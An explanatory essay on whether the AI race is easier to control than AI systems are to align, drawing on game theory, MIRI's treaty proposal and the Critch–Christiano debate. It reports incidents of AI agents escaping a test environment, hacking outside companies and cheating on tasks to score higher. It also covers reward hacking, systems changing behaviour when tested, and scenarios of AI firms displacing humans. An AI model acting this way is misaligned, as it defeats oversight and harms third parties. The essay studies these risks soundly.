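# Whether the AI race is easier to control than AI systems are to align

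## What the question asks

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. The AI race is the competition between companies, and between the United States and China, to build more capable AI first. People who worry about advanced AI usually worry about both, but they disagree about where the effort should go. Some think the race is the better target, and perhaps the easier one, because it determines how fast companies build AI systems and how much care they take, while alignment research addresses only the systems themselves. Others think that rivals with this much money and national pride at stake will not slow down, and that the technical problem is the one people can solve.

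### Alignment

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour as a list of rules. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, they reward a system when its output scores well on a measure that stands in for what they want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways the system's behaviour can still differ from what they want. The system may find an unintended way to earn the reward. It may also behave well throughout training for reasons nobody knows, since many different goals would produce the same good behaviour, and then act differently in an unfamiliar situation. Testing may not reveal these problems, because the most capable systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

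In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was running its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, through a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents escaped the locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The larger fear is that systems far more capable than people could do enormous damage as a by-product of pursuing some goal, even without hostility. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

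### Who is racing

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three real competitors at the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, gives them the same model score, annualised revenue of $81 billion and about $70 billion respectively, and valuations of roughly $1.2 trillion each. Anthropic has committed $895 billion to computing power and OpenAI $750 billion.

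China has dozens of developers and no equivalent trio. They include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance and the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Much of what they release is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run the trained model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days such models take to match scores that closed models had already reached. On December 3, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

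Competition for customers among dozens of Chinese firms does not show that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is. They see neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor public talk in Beijing of building superintelligence before America does. They add that China may start racing if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

### Three levels at which one can act

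The lowest level is the system itself, including how developers train and test it and what tools they have for overseeing it while it works. The next level is the developer's choices, such as how soon to release a model and how many researchers and chips to assign to safety. The highest level is the incentives behind those choices, chiefly profit, prestige and rivalry between states. Alignment researchers work on the system, while people who want to control the race try to change the incentives or restrict the choices directly with rules.

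The alignment tax connects the system to the developer's choices. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra developer time, computing power and money that an aligned system takes compared with an unaligned one, plus any lost performance. If there were no tax, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned version, while a total tax would mean that alignment destroyed everything useful about the system, leaving only unaligned AI or none. The actual tax is presumably somewhere in between, and the higher it is, the stronger the temptation to skip alignment. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the extreme example of a proposal to "only build AI as capable as that of 2010", which would be perfectly safe but hopeless in practice because too many people would gain by ignoring it.

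The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between making developers willing to pay the alignment tax and making the tax smaller. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes one way to make it smaller, which is to add synthetic text to a model's training data. The method needs no new algorithm and reduces general ability only slightly, so even a hurried company might adopt it. Incentives affect whether developers are willing to pay the tax.

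The incentives to race are strong. By Axios' figures, roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on AI. Prestige is another incentive. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their expectations, pointed out in Time in 2023 that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune care a good deal. Governments also cite competition. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in September 2026 "because the Chinese won't pause". Companies make related arguments, and Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in developing AI. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), competition leads every company to invest less in safety than it would prefer, yet they all end up in about the same relative positions anyway.

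### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists' standard model for that sort of trap is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply the model to two countries that can each develop AI at a baseline pace or accelerate by cutting back on safety.

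Their model has four ingredients. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the careful one still has some chance x, below one half, of coming first. And if either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. Take some invented values: A = 10, B = 2, x = 1/4 and c = 1. The expected payoffs, with Country 1's first in each pair, are then:

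| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1: accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by holding back. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by holding back. Country 1 therefore does better by accelerating in either case. The same is true for Country 2, so both accelerate and get 5 each, when they could have had 6 each if both had held back.

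This happens whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c. The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not, here 2. Raise c from 1 to 3 and the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it is sure of the other's restraint. So a good deal depends on a number that nobody has measured, and on whether both governments believe roughly the same thing about it. (Abraham and colleagues assume that they do.)

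In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace thinks people assign the wrong payoffs to the AI race. She distinguishes the claim that people are racing from the claim that racing is in their interest. Several cities could all rush to haul wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that a rival will get the treasure first, even if the horses contain soldiers. If the AI is the likely winner of an AI race, then rushing is a mistake even for a selfish player, and persuading the players of that may be the way out. A company's payoffs can still differ from a country's, since the company's investors collect the winnings while everyone shares the catastrophe.

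### Three claims that often run together

People who say that the race is the real problem may mean any of the following:

1. The race is a cause of unsafe systems.
2. Controlling the race is necessary for safety.
3. Controlling the race is easier than alignment.

The claim about causes has decent support, though from expert opinion rather than measured frequencies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that it would lead to catastrophe (roughly a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years if nobody adds new safeguards.

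When experts in the same survey imagined that institutions had put pragmatic safeguards in place, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics no longer exceeded 10%, while the estimated chance from AI systems' dangerous capabilities still did. This is only weak evidence that the race is easier to control, because the dispute is mostly about whether anyone can get such safeguards adopted.

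The claim that AI safety requires slowing the race is stronger than the claim that racing makes AI less safe. *Alignment is not all you need* makes a case for the stronger claim, listing coordination as a separate hurdle because a race may push even "safe" actors into unsafe deployment. How convincing this is depends on the alignment tax, the extra resources needed to make a system aligned. If alignment methods were ready and needed few extra resources, a racing company would have no reason to leave them out. If they need many, or will take longer to invent than the race allows, slowing down looks much more like a requirement.

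Even if racing causes the danger and controlling it is necessary, it does not follow that controlling it is easier than aligning AI systems. A town might drink from a river polluted by twenty tanneries upstream, with so much discharge that even the best possible filter would fail. The town would then need both a filter and a cut in discharge. But if the tanneries were across a border, employed half the province there, and were beyond the power of any court the town could reach, the filter would be much easier to get than the cut. If there were instead a single tannery inside the town limits, the cut might be easier, although the tannery would still be the cause and the cut would still be necessary.

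The claim about ease could also be true if the others were false. If competition added only modestly to the danger, a delay might still be the easiest way to give researchers more time.

### Four things "controlling the race" can mean

Controlling the race covers any measure that changes how fast rivals build or what they gain by being first. The weakest form is one company restraining itself, as OpenAI did when it paused its own model training after the July hacking incident. OpenAI needed no one else's consent to do this, but the pause didn't bind any other company.

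Another possible way to control the race is agreement among companies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that developers coordinate and share safety research to keep competition from becoming a race to the bottom. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry. Siegler notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that other AI leaders have endorsed the idea.

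National law binds companies whether they agree or not. Siegler also mentions a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release, which could become this type of control if it had legal force. Several American states have considered requiring outside audits. Such laws do not directly control developers abroad.

International agreement is the strongest form, and in 2026 advocates of pacing (deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up) asked Washington to support it. Rendall and colleagues survey proposals that range from limits on superintelligence research to a worldwide moratorium to a single international project like those planned for atomic energy after the Second World War.

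It is easy to confuse the weak and strong forms of race control. The most readily available evidence that control is feasible concerns the weak forms, since companies do sometimes pause. The argument that control is necessary usually concerns the strong forms, because a company's rivals can continue while it pauses. An argument that race control is both feasible and necessary has to show both for the same measure.

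### Easier, or a better use of the next dollar

Philanthropists who compare problems use a formula with three factors. Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 for the charity researchers GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt made it quantitative the following year, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*. It reads:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

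The factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness. Tractability is how much of a problem a given increase in effort solves. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem receives now, which determines the proportional increase from one more person or dollar. The intermediate units cancel when the three are multiplied.

"Easier" can mislead because it suggests tractability alone, and extra money can achieve more on a harder problem if that problem is more neglected. In an invented example, two problems are equally important. The first gets $100 million a year, and doubling that would solve 5% of it. The second gets $10 million, and doubling that would solve only 1%. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase for the first problem and solves 0.05% of it. For the second, it is a 10% increase and solves 0.1%, so the money does twice as much good there.

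The formula works best where returns diminish because the best opportunities are funded first. Technical research may well fit that pattern, but a treaty may not, since years of diplomacy can yield nothing until the last holdout signs. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* handles all-or-nothing cases by expected value, so a 10% chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. That is reasonable, but someone still has to estimate the probability.

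80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, also warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. Either problem in this comparison can be made to look easier by defining it narrowly. Passing an audit law in one American state will look easy compared with aligning a superintelligence, and stopping one known kind of cheating in today's models will look easy compared with negotiating a treaty between the United States and China.

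## The case for working on the race first

People worried about an AI race long before there was much of one. According to a 2011 write-up, given plenty of time and a careful central effort, developers could very probably avoid disaster by giving up the riskier ways of building AI, but an arms race might not leave room for such caution.

Some people go further and say that AI safety researchers have their priorities backwards. As one commenter on an online forum put it, "Cooperation is the hard problem, alignment is downstream." The earliest clear case for this view seems to be *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a November 2020 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. He judged some popular branches of alignment research "not particularly helpful" for preventing extinction, and favoured research on helping many people and many AI systems get along. Two years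 later, Katja Grace complained of a double standard. She wrote that people around her had spent a decade and a half trying to design a benevolent superintelligence, and then dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious.

People who favor working on the race first usually argue that competition sets the speed of AI development, so it determines how long alignment researchers have and whether companies use what they find. They say that nobody will solve alignment in time at the present speed, and that even if somebody does, aligned systems that compete with one another may still take control away from people. They also say that surprisingly few people would need to agree to slow down. Only this last claim gives a reason to think that anyone can control the race, since the others are about why the race matters or why alignment is hard.

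### Less time, and less care

Speed could hurt alignment by leaving fewer years to invent alignment methods, or by tempting companies to skip methods they already have.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) points out that delaying AI by a year allows another year of safety research. Politics or public opinion may also shift in that time. The delay gives eight billion people another year each, and only a tiny part of that time has to be useful. The value of the extra year depends on when it comes. Grace concedes that safety research may go better with more advanced systems to study, in which case a developer with a small lead should wait and slow down later. She thinks that question could go either way.

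One reader of the essay answered the argument from care by saying that the main obstacle to safety was a shortage of good ideas and of people to carry them out, rather than haste. The reader also said that AI companies could show much more restraint without giving up much that they wanted. If so, slowing the race wouldn't by itself make companies more careful, but it would give people more time to come up with ideas. Jakub Pachocki's warning that no lab had solved alignment also suggests that the methods don't exist yet. The argument from time therefore looks stronger than the argument from care.

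### MIRI gives up on solving alignment in time

The best-known converts to working on the race are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that helped to found the field of alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others started it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It spent years on the theory of how an ideal agent would reason, and in 2017 it began a programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the 2017 push had "largely failed".

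At the start of 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One reason he gave was that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. In a poll of its researchers, the median guess was that AI with general human-level abilities was nine years away. The other reason was that the public had taken the warnings better than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium was Time's most visited page for a week, and Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum on AI by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

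Until then MIRI had put more hope in alignment than in a treaty, so the same people compared the two problems twice and changed their answer. But Bourgon wrote that policy work to stop the race seemed "very unlikely to save us", and that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to.

MIRI's leaders also disagree about why alignment is out of reach, which affects what a slowdown could achieve. Soares regards it as a fairly normal scientific problem and despairs mainly because hardly anyone works on the difficult parts. On that view, a few more decades could well be enough if more people worked on them. Yudkowsky has said that today's civilisation could not solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because it cannot tell real progress from fake. He wants people to find ways of making humans more intelligent first, and to leave alignment to those smarter humans. If he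 is right, a pause of a few years would achieve very little, and the case for controlling the race becomes a case for an open-ended halt.

Some readers of Bourgon's announcement thought that MIRI was too sure of itself. One guessed that only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, too few for their failure to show much, and added that sciences sometimes advance quickly just after seeming stuck. Wei Dai, who had been arguing with MIRI about these questions since at least 2011, doubted that anyone could know so far in advance how hard alignment would be. He estimated about a 50% chance of losing most of the future's value through an alignment failure and, if alignment succeeded, about a 50% chance of losing it some other way. He thought these risks were more than enough to justify something like a pause, which shows that a person can favour slowing down without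 believing that alignment is hopeless.

The most direct argument that stopping the race is easier than solving alignment comes from MIRI's Rob Bensinger. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the US government should win the race and solve alignment along the way. Bensinger replied that this would require several scientific breakthroughs within a few years, in a field that had progressed slowly, and then extremely precise behaviour from a giant bureaucracy. He compared it to opening a thirty-digit combination lock. A ban, he argued, only requires governments to lean strongly towards "no" on a yes-or-no question, and they ban much less dangerous things all the time.

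This comparison flatters the ban, as MIRI's own draft of one shows. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* had favoured building an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, and later using it. In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published an example of the agreement this would need, between the United States and China at first and then open to other countries. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through its fifteen articles. Among other things, they would:

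- prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require monitoring and approval for runs above 10²²;
- move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth, into supervised buildings;
- restrict research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- permit, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on places where someone is building superintelligence.

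GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, by the estimate MIRI cites, and about 30 models had done so by 2025. The limit of 10²⁴ is less than a tenth of what GPT-4 took. The restrictions on research are there because a limit on training wouldn't last without them. In a December 2025 post, MIRI's governance team calculated that the computation needed to match an existing model may fall by a factor of 60 in a year. At that rate, a training run at the limit could achieve next year what takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations now.

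As Bensinger points out, none of this requires a scientific breakthrough comparable to solving alignment. It does require two rival governments to supervise chips, factories and researchers for as long as the danger lasts. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) say they believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments carried it out today. They also say the political will for it does not exist.

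MIRI answers that political will often looks absent until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. It suggests starting with a joint promise not to use AI for attacks on critical infrastructure, then adding advance notice of large training runs, and only later binding limits. The summer of 2026 was an early test of whether a near miss creates political will. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that, besides the hacking in July, OpenAI's agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. MIRI notes that after these incidents, AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees called for a possible industry slowdown. The US Treasury Secretary still rejected a pause.

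*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that the three writers were marking, became a bestseller in 2025. It argues that with anything like current methods and understanding, a superintelligence built by anybody would kill everybody. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) gives the reasoning in steps. AI will not stop at human level, superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals of its own, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and wrong goals in so capable a system would be lethal. Someone who accepts all of that has no reason to care which country wins the race, but someone who puts the chance of disaster nearer 5% may well fear a rival's victory more. This is why debates about the race keep returning to how hard alignment is.

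MIRI has reorganized to fit its conclusion. By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) had scaled back its ambitions for alignment research and was hiring for communications and governance. A year later, MIRI (2025) reported that it had about seven people in communications, did only a small amount of alignment research in-house, and spent roughly $7.1 million that year. MIRI says it asked donors for $6 million and received $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds. These sums are better evidence that work on an international halt is neglected than that it is tractable.

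### Aligned systems that still push people out

MIRI's case depends on alignment being very hard, while Critch's is meant to hold even if companies get fairly good at it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction but no single person or machine is the cause. "Multipolar" means that many powerful actors share the world, rather than one dominating it.

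In the main story, companies buy software that can do a manager's job, and those that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, because people are slow, and after some years they form a "production web" that can run without anyone else. Their goods are so cheap that no court can find a harm to punish. By the time people are certain the companies aren't working in their interest, they depend on them for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

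Critch then changes the details and gets the same ending. In some versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate to keep up with the companies. In another, strict countries lose business to lax ones and loosen their rules. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue whoever performs each part. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Talking the whole group out of the restaurant can be easier than talking one person out of it. Critch suspects that changing the pressure on all AI systems might likewise be easier than aligning or shutting down particular ones.

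He also thinks that companies will pay for a lot of alignment work anyway, because they want their systems to do what they want. Nobody has the same commercial reason to work out how rival companies or countries could reach a deal, so he would have the next talented researcher work on that problem. He said he would reconsider if the big technology companies stopped trying to make their systems obey them.

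Paul Christiano, replying under the post, objected that the systems in the story are simply misaligned. In his view, a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent is an automated chief executive that keeps the board happy from one meeting to the next while drifting away from what the board really wants. He asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't tell the board where things were heading. Critch answered that the board has told it to check in less often because the meetings slow the company down. Every board wishes the others would stop giving this instruction, but none of them manages to arrange it.

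Christiano has the stronger argument if alignment includes doing what people intend when nobody is checking. In Critch's own story, the companies' true objectives are opaque leftovers from training. The production web therefore shows how competition might lead a board to accept a poorly aligned system, not that aligned systems are insufficient. This is close to the earlier point about haste.

Christiano also doubted that competition would squeeze people out quickly. Suppose that on average everyone reinvests 99% of their income, while one family reinvests 95% and lives on the rest. He reckoned that the family's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the family keeps more, 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) or about 69% of its original share, and is vastly richer than before. This assumes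 that nobody steals the family's property and that living well costs only a few per cent of income. Critch thinks the early gap could be larger. A less scrupulous business culture might make one country more productive, its rival might copy it, and each step might be too small to make the leaders negotiate.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought that governments would step in to slow AI development. The United States, its allies and China made up a large part of the world economy, and they had regulated companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. If these governments had AI advisers aligned well enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe, the advisers would warn them, and a few governments could force a slowdown. Shulman concluded that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk. His argument shares the race-first premise that few actors have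 to cooperate, but it depends on aligned advisers to make their cooperation likely.

Another of Critch's scenarios is harder to attribute to misalignment. Two countries each set up an automated system to detect an attack and retaliate with full force. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. Neither system had the wrong goal, and the danger came partly from the threats the countries had made to each other. Shulman replied to a similar scenario that leaders would have to hand irreversible control to systems that were bad at predicting disaster. Another participant was less sure that leaders would avoid this, since they might see the systems excel at other tasks and assume they could predict disaster too.

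Christiano and Critch had a more basic disagreement about whether cooperation is the problem. Christiano argued that every story of failure contains some other problem that people would like to cooperate to solve. He said working on cooperation should therefore be compared with working directly on that problem, and he thought aligning individual systems was the easiest way to make progress. Critch denied having held that cooperation itself was the problem. He said that "Failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem", and he thought solving it would take both cooperation and alignment. His post likewise calls both kinds of intervention "arguably necessary".

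The remaining dispute was mostly about which problem the next researcher should work on. Critch put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures racing each other to extinction this century by giving up control of their technology, and at most about 3% on a single system or group taking over the world. He gave no calculation for either figure. Christiano agreed that better cooperation would be valuable, but he expected more from improving it among existing people and institutions than from the technical work on bargaining between AI systems that Critch recommended. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment, guessed that an extra technical researcher should work on intent alignment, but he thought this mattered less than which problem the researcher found more interesting.

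Christiano's reply does not address one reason for doubting that alignment is enough. A superintelligence that perfectly obeyed one president or chief executive would be a danger to everybody else. The forum commenter who called alignment "downstream" also finds hope in this, because almost nobody in any country or company would be the person in charge. Nearly everyone therefore has a selfish reason to prefer shared control, which was less obviously true of nuclear weapons. But a slowdown needs the agreement of the few people who might end up in charge.

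### How many people would have to agree

Grace's 2022 essay is the main attempt to show that a slowdown is less far-fetched than it sounds. She tentatively thought it was a good idea. Her strongest claim was that people should judge a slowdown by the standard they apply to technical alignment, where they respond to huge obstacles by making a huge effort.

She begins by noting that people often hold back valuable technologies out of caution. The US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year. Nuclear power, genetically modified food and recreational drugs have all developed more slowly than they could have. Countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic enhancement, even though they have no explicit agreement and enhancement might make them more competitive. These examples show that people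 can resist economic pressure, but they include only cases where restraint succeeded. None of those technologies had anything like AI's billion users or its share of the stock market when the restraint began.

A better reason to think the race is easier to control than AI is to align is that slowing something down takes little understanding. Clumsy regulation often delays things, usually by accident. Grace observes that a person needs to know much less about a car to break it than to make it run. An alignment method has to work, perhaps on the first serious attempt, whereas a crude rule can still delay developers by months. But a crude rule may delay the careful developers without slowing the reckless ones.

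Grace also argues that AI developers are not necessarily in an ordinary arms race. In one of her simple games, two players choose whether to build AI. Each player who builds loses 1 whatever happens. If either builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both lose 10. If there is no catastrophe, a lone builder takes 10 from the other player. This game is a stag hunt, where each player does best by copying the other.

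The result depends heavily on her 50% figure. If p is the chance of catastrophe, a lone builder expects −1 − 10p + 10(1 − p), or 9 − 20p, compared with 0 if both hold back. Building alone is therefore better than mutual restraint whenever p is below 45%. The median machine-learning researcher she cites gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity, and at those odds both players build. But extinction is presumably much worse than losing to a rival. If it counts as −100 instead of −10, building alone is better only when p is below about 8%. Persuading the players that the danger is real could then be enough to make them want mutual restraint. They would still need some way of checking on each other, because a player who expects the rival to build anyway does better by building too until p reaches 90%.

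Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would produce "a decent slow-down", though she added that she had little evidence. In *An easy coordination problem?*, published in April, Grace (2026) reduces the list to about five people. Four of them, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, all say that AI is a huge danger, and they are rich, capable and used to getting their way. She suggests that if they decided together to pause, it would happen. She grants that the leader of China is also necessary, but questions why that would be a problem and suggests that one of the four could contact him.

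Grace's questions expose how vague the usual pessimism is, but they have possible answers. Antitrust law limits what competing companies may agree on. Investors could replace a chief executive who paused, and researchers could leave for a company that hadn't. The list also omits potential racers. Grace's earlier essay quotes Yudkowsky's warning that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. The best Chinese open-weight model was already close behind. Five people might be able to start a slowdown, but they would need authority over later developers to sustain it.

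By the autumn of 2026, the guess that lab leaders could be convinced looked fairly good, since several were publicly asking for a slowdown. But they were asking Washington to make it happen, so it looked less likely that convincing them would be enough.

### Harder, or impossible

The argument so far has been that competition makes alignment harder. Some people say it makes alignment impossible. When readers told one online essayist that the dangers of racing were already well known, the essayist replied that earlier writers had been too timid to say more than "difficult". The essayist argues that a developer who puts effort into alignment will lose to one who doesn't, so competition will eliminate alignment as it eliminates anything else that doesn't help a developer win.

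This is true only of alignment that burdens a system's owner without bringing any benefit, and much of it does bring a benefit. An agent that ignores instructions or breaks into other companies is a worse product, and customers and lawyers will notice. Competition is much less likely to reward good behaviour in situations that haven't come up yet, since nobody can see it in a product demonstration. Critch made a more careful version of the point to Christiano. He expected companies to deploy systems once they were reliable enough to give their owners an advantage, which could be much less reliable than a world full of such systems would need. That is worrying, but better alignment methods could still help by making the missing reliability easier to achieve.

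Careless developers also need time to drive out careful ones, and Christiano's savings example shows that a small burden can take a very long time to matter. Meanwhile, governments can impose that burden on everyone. The claim that alignment is impossible under competition depends on both a large burden and governments that never impose it on everyone, and the essayist gives figures for neither.

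One reader objected that companies don't knowingly kill themselves to beat a rival. The essayist agreed that racers don't think they are committing suicide, but said the incentives would lead them to it anyway. In Grace's game, however, the incentive to build disappears once players believe catastrophe is likely enough, so competition doesn't necessarily lead to that outcome.

The essayist also expects a sufficiently intelligent machine to get round any barrier people design. If that is right, a careful developer with no competitors and a century to spare would fail too, and slowing the race could only postpone the disaster. That would be a reason never to build such a machine, but not a reason to control the race in order to give alignment a chance.

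Critch, Grace and MIRI do not go that far. Critch told Christiano that neither cooperation nor alignment was "all you need". Despite its pessimism, MIRI says that the time gained by its agreement should be used partly for research on how to design superhuman minds safely.

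## The case for working on the systems first

The simplest reason to think that aligning AI systems is easier than controlling the race is that it requires less agreement. By Grace's count, four chief executives and the leader of China would have to agree to a slowdown, while a researcher with an idea for making AI systems more honest doesn't need agreement from any of them.

People who favour working on the systems first usually have other reasons too. They say that one party cheating could undo any deal to slow down, that a pause might make a catastrophe more likely, and that campaigning against AI companies would lose alignment researchers the companies' help.

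### One method that everyone can use

Finding an alignment method depends mostly on the best effort anyone makes, while an agreement to slow down depends on the worst. Suppose that ten teams look for a method, and each independently has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Now suppose that ten countries and companies agree to slow down, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word. The chance that all ten keep their word is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

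These numbers are invented, and they overstate the case for research, because ten teams that face the same obstacle will tend to fail together, while countries that see others complying may be more likely to comply themselves. Still, the example illustrates how someone can be pessimistic about every research project and prefer research to a treaty.

Once somebody publishes a method, other developers can copy it. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that rate highly. By early 2023 all the leading labs were using some version of it, without having to negotiate an agreement first. Gerald Monroe, commenting on Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), said that the United States had shared with the Soviet Union the technology for preventing unauthorised use of a nuclear warhead,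 so that the Soviets could make their own weapons safer. He thought that AI labs could release safety tools for the same reason, and that almost everyone might adopt them voluntarily, as with the Linux operating system.

But companies adopted human feedback because it turned models that were hard to control into chatbots that people would pay for. The alignment method that spread most easily also gave them a product to race over. A method with drawbacks for its users would spread more slowly. Every developer whose systems could do enormous damage has to use the method, so one holdout may be enough for disaster. Alignment then has the same weakness as a treaty, but at a later stage.

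Research can help there too, by lowering the alignment tax. If lowering it raised each of ten developers' chance of adopting an alignment method from 90% to 99%, the chance that all ten would adopt it would rise from 35% to 90%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that moving resources into alignment would serve even each lab's selfish interests, and that all of them invest far too little in it.

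Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2023, a year before he proposed that the US government should win the race. He wrote that even someone who cared only about winning should want to solve alignment, because nobody would let a company deploy a system that had, for example, a 10% chance of destroying humanity. He expected the public to react as it had to Covid, when Americans went from ignoring the virus to locking down within weeks. A developer without a convincing solution might then be unable to deploy its system.

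He also thought hardly anyone had tried to solve alignment. He counted about 300 alignment researchers against at least 100,000 people in machine learning, and about seven people on the OpenAI team that worked on aligning superhuman systems. He argued that an effort of that size couldn't have built GPT-4 either, so its failure to solve alignment was almost no evidence that the problem was too hard. That is a fair answer to some of MIRI's despair, but not to Yudkowsky's worry that researchers can't tell real progress from fake.

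Aschenbrenner's prediction about deployment looks weaker so far. Companies have deployed AI to a billion people while OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab has solved alignment. Aschenbrenner was writing about superhuman systems, so he may still be right, and Axios reports that the July hacking led OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier development. But public pressure gives companies much more reason to fix failures that make the news than to look for ones nobody has seen.

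One reader replied that believing in a solution to alignment could be dangerous, because it encourages companies to rush ahead and lets governments assume that clever people are handling the problem. The reader thought it odd to be so hopeful about alignment while having so little hope that eight billion people could restrain 100,000 or so developers.

### The temptation to cheat

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a treaty could not be relied on because the incentive to break out of it would be too great. A government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to sign will also realise that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Its reason for signing is therefore also a reason to cheat, and each side's fear that the other will cheat adds to the temptation.

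He contrasted this with nuclear arms control. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals, each kept thousands of warheads, so a secret programme to build more would have changed little. An agreement to keep no warheads would be far less stable, because the first country to build a few could threaten everybody else. He thought a halt to AI would resemble an agreement to keep none.

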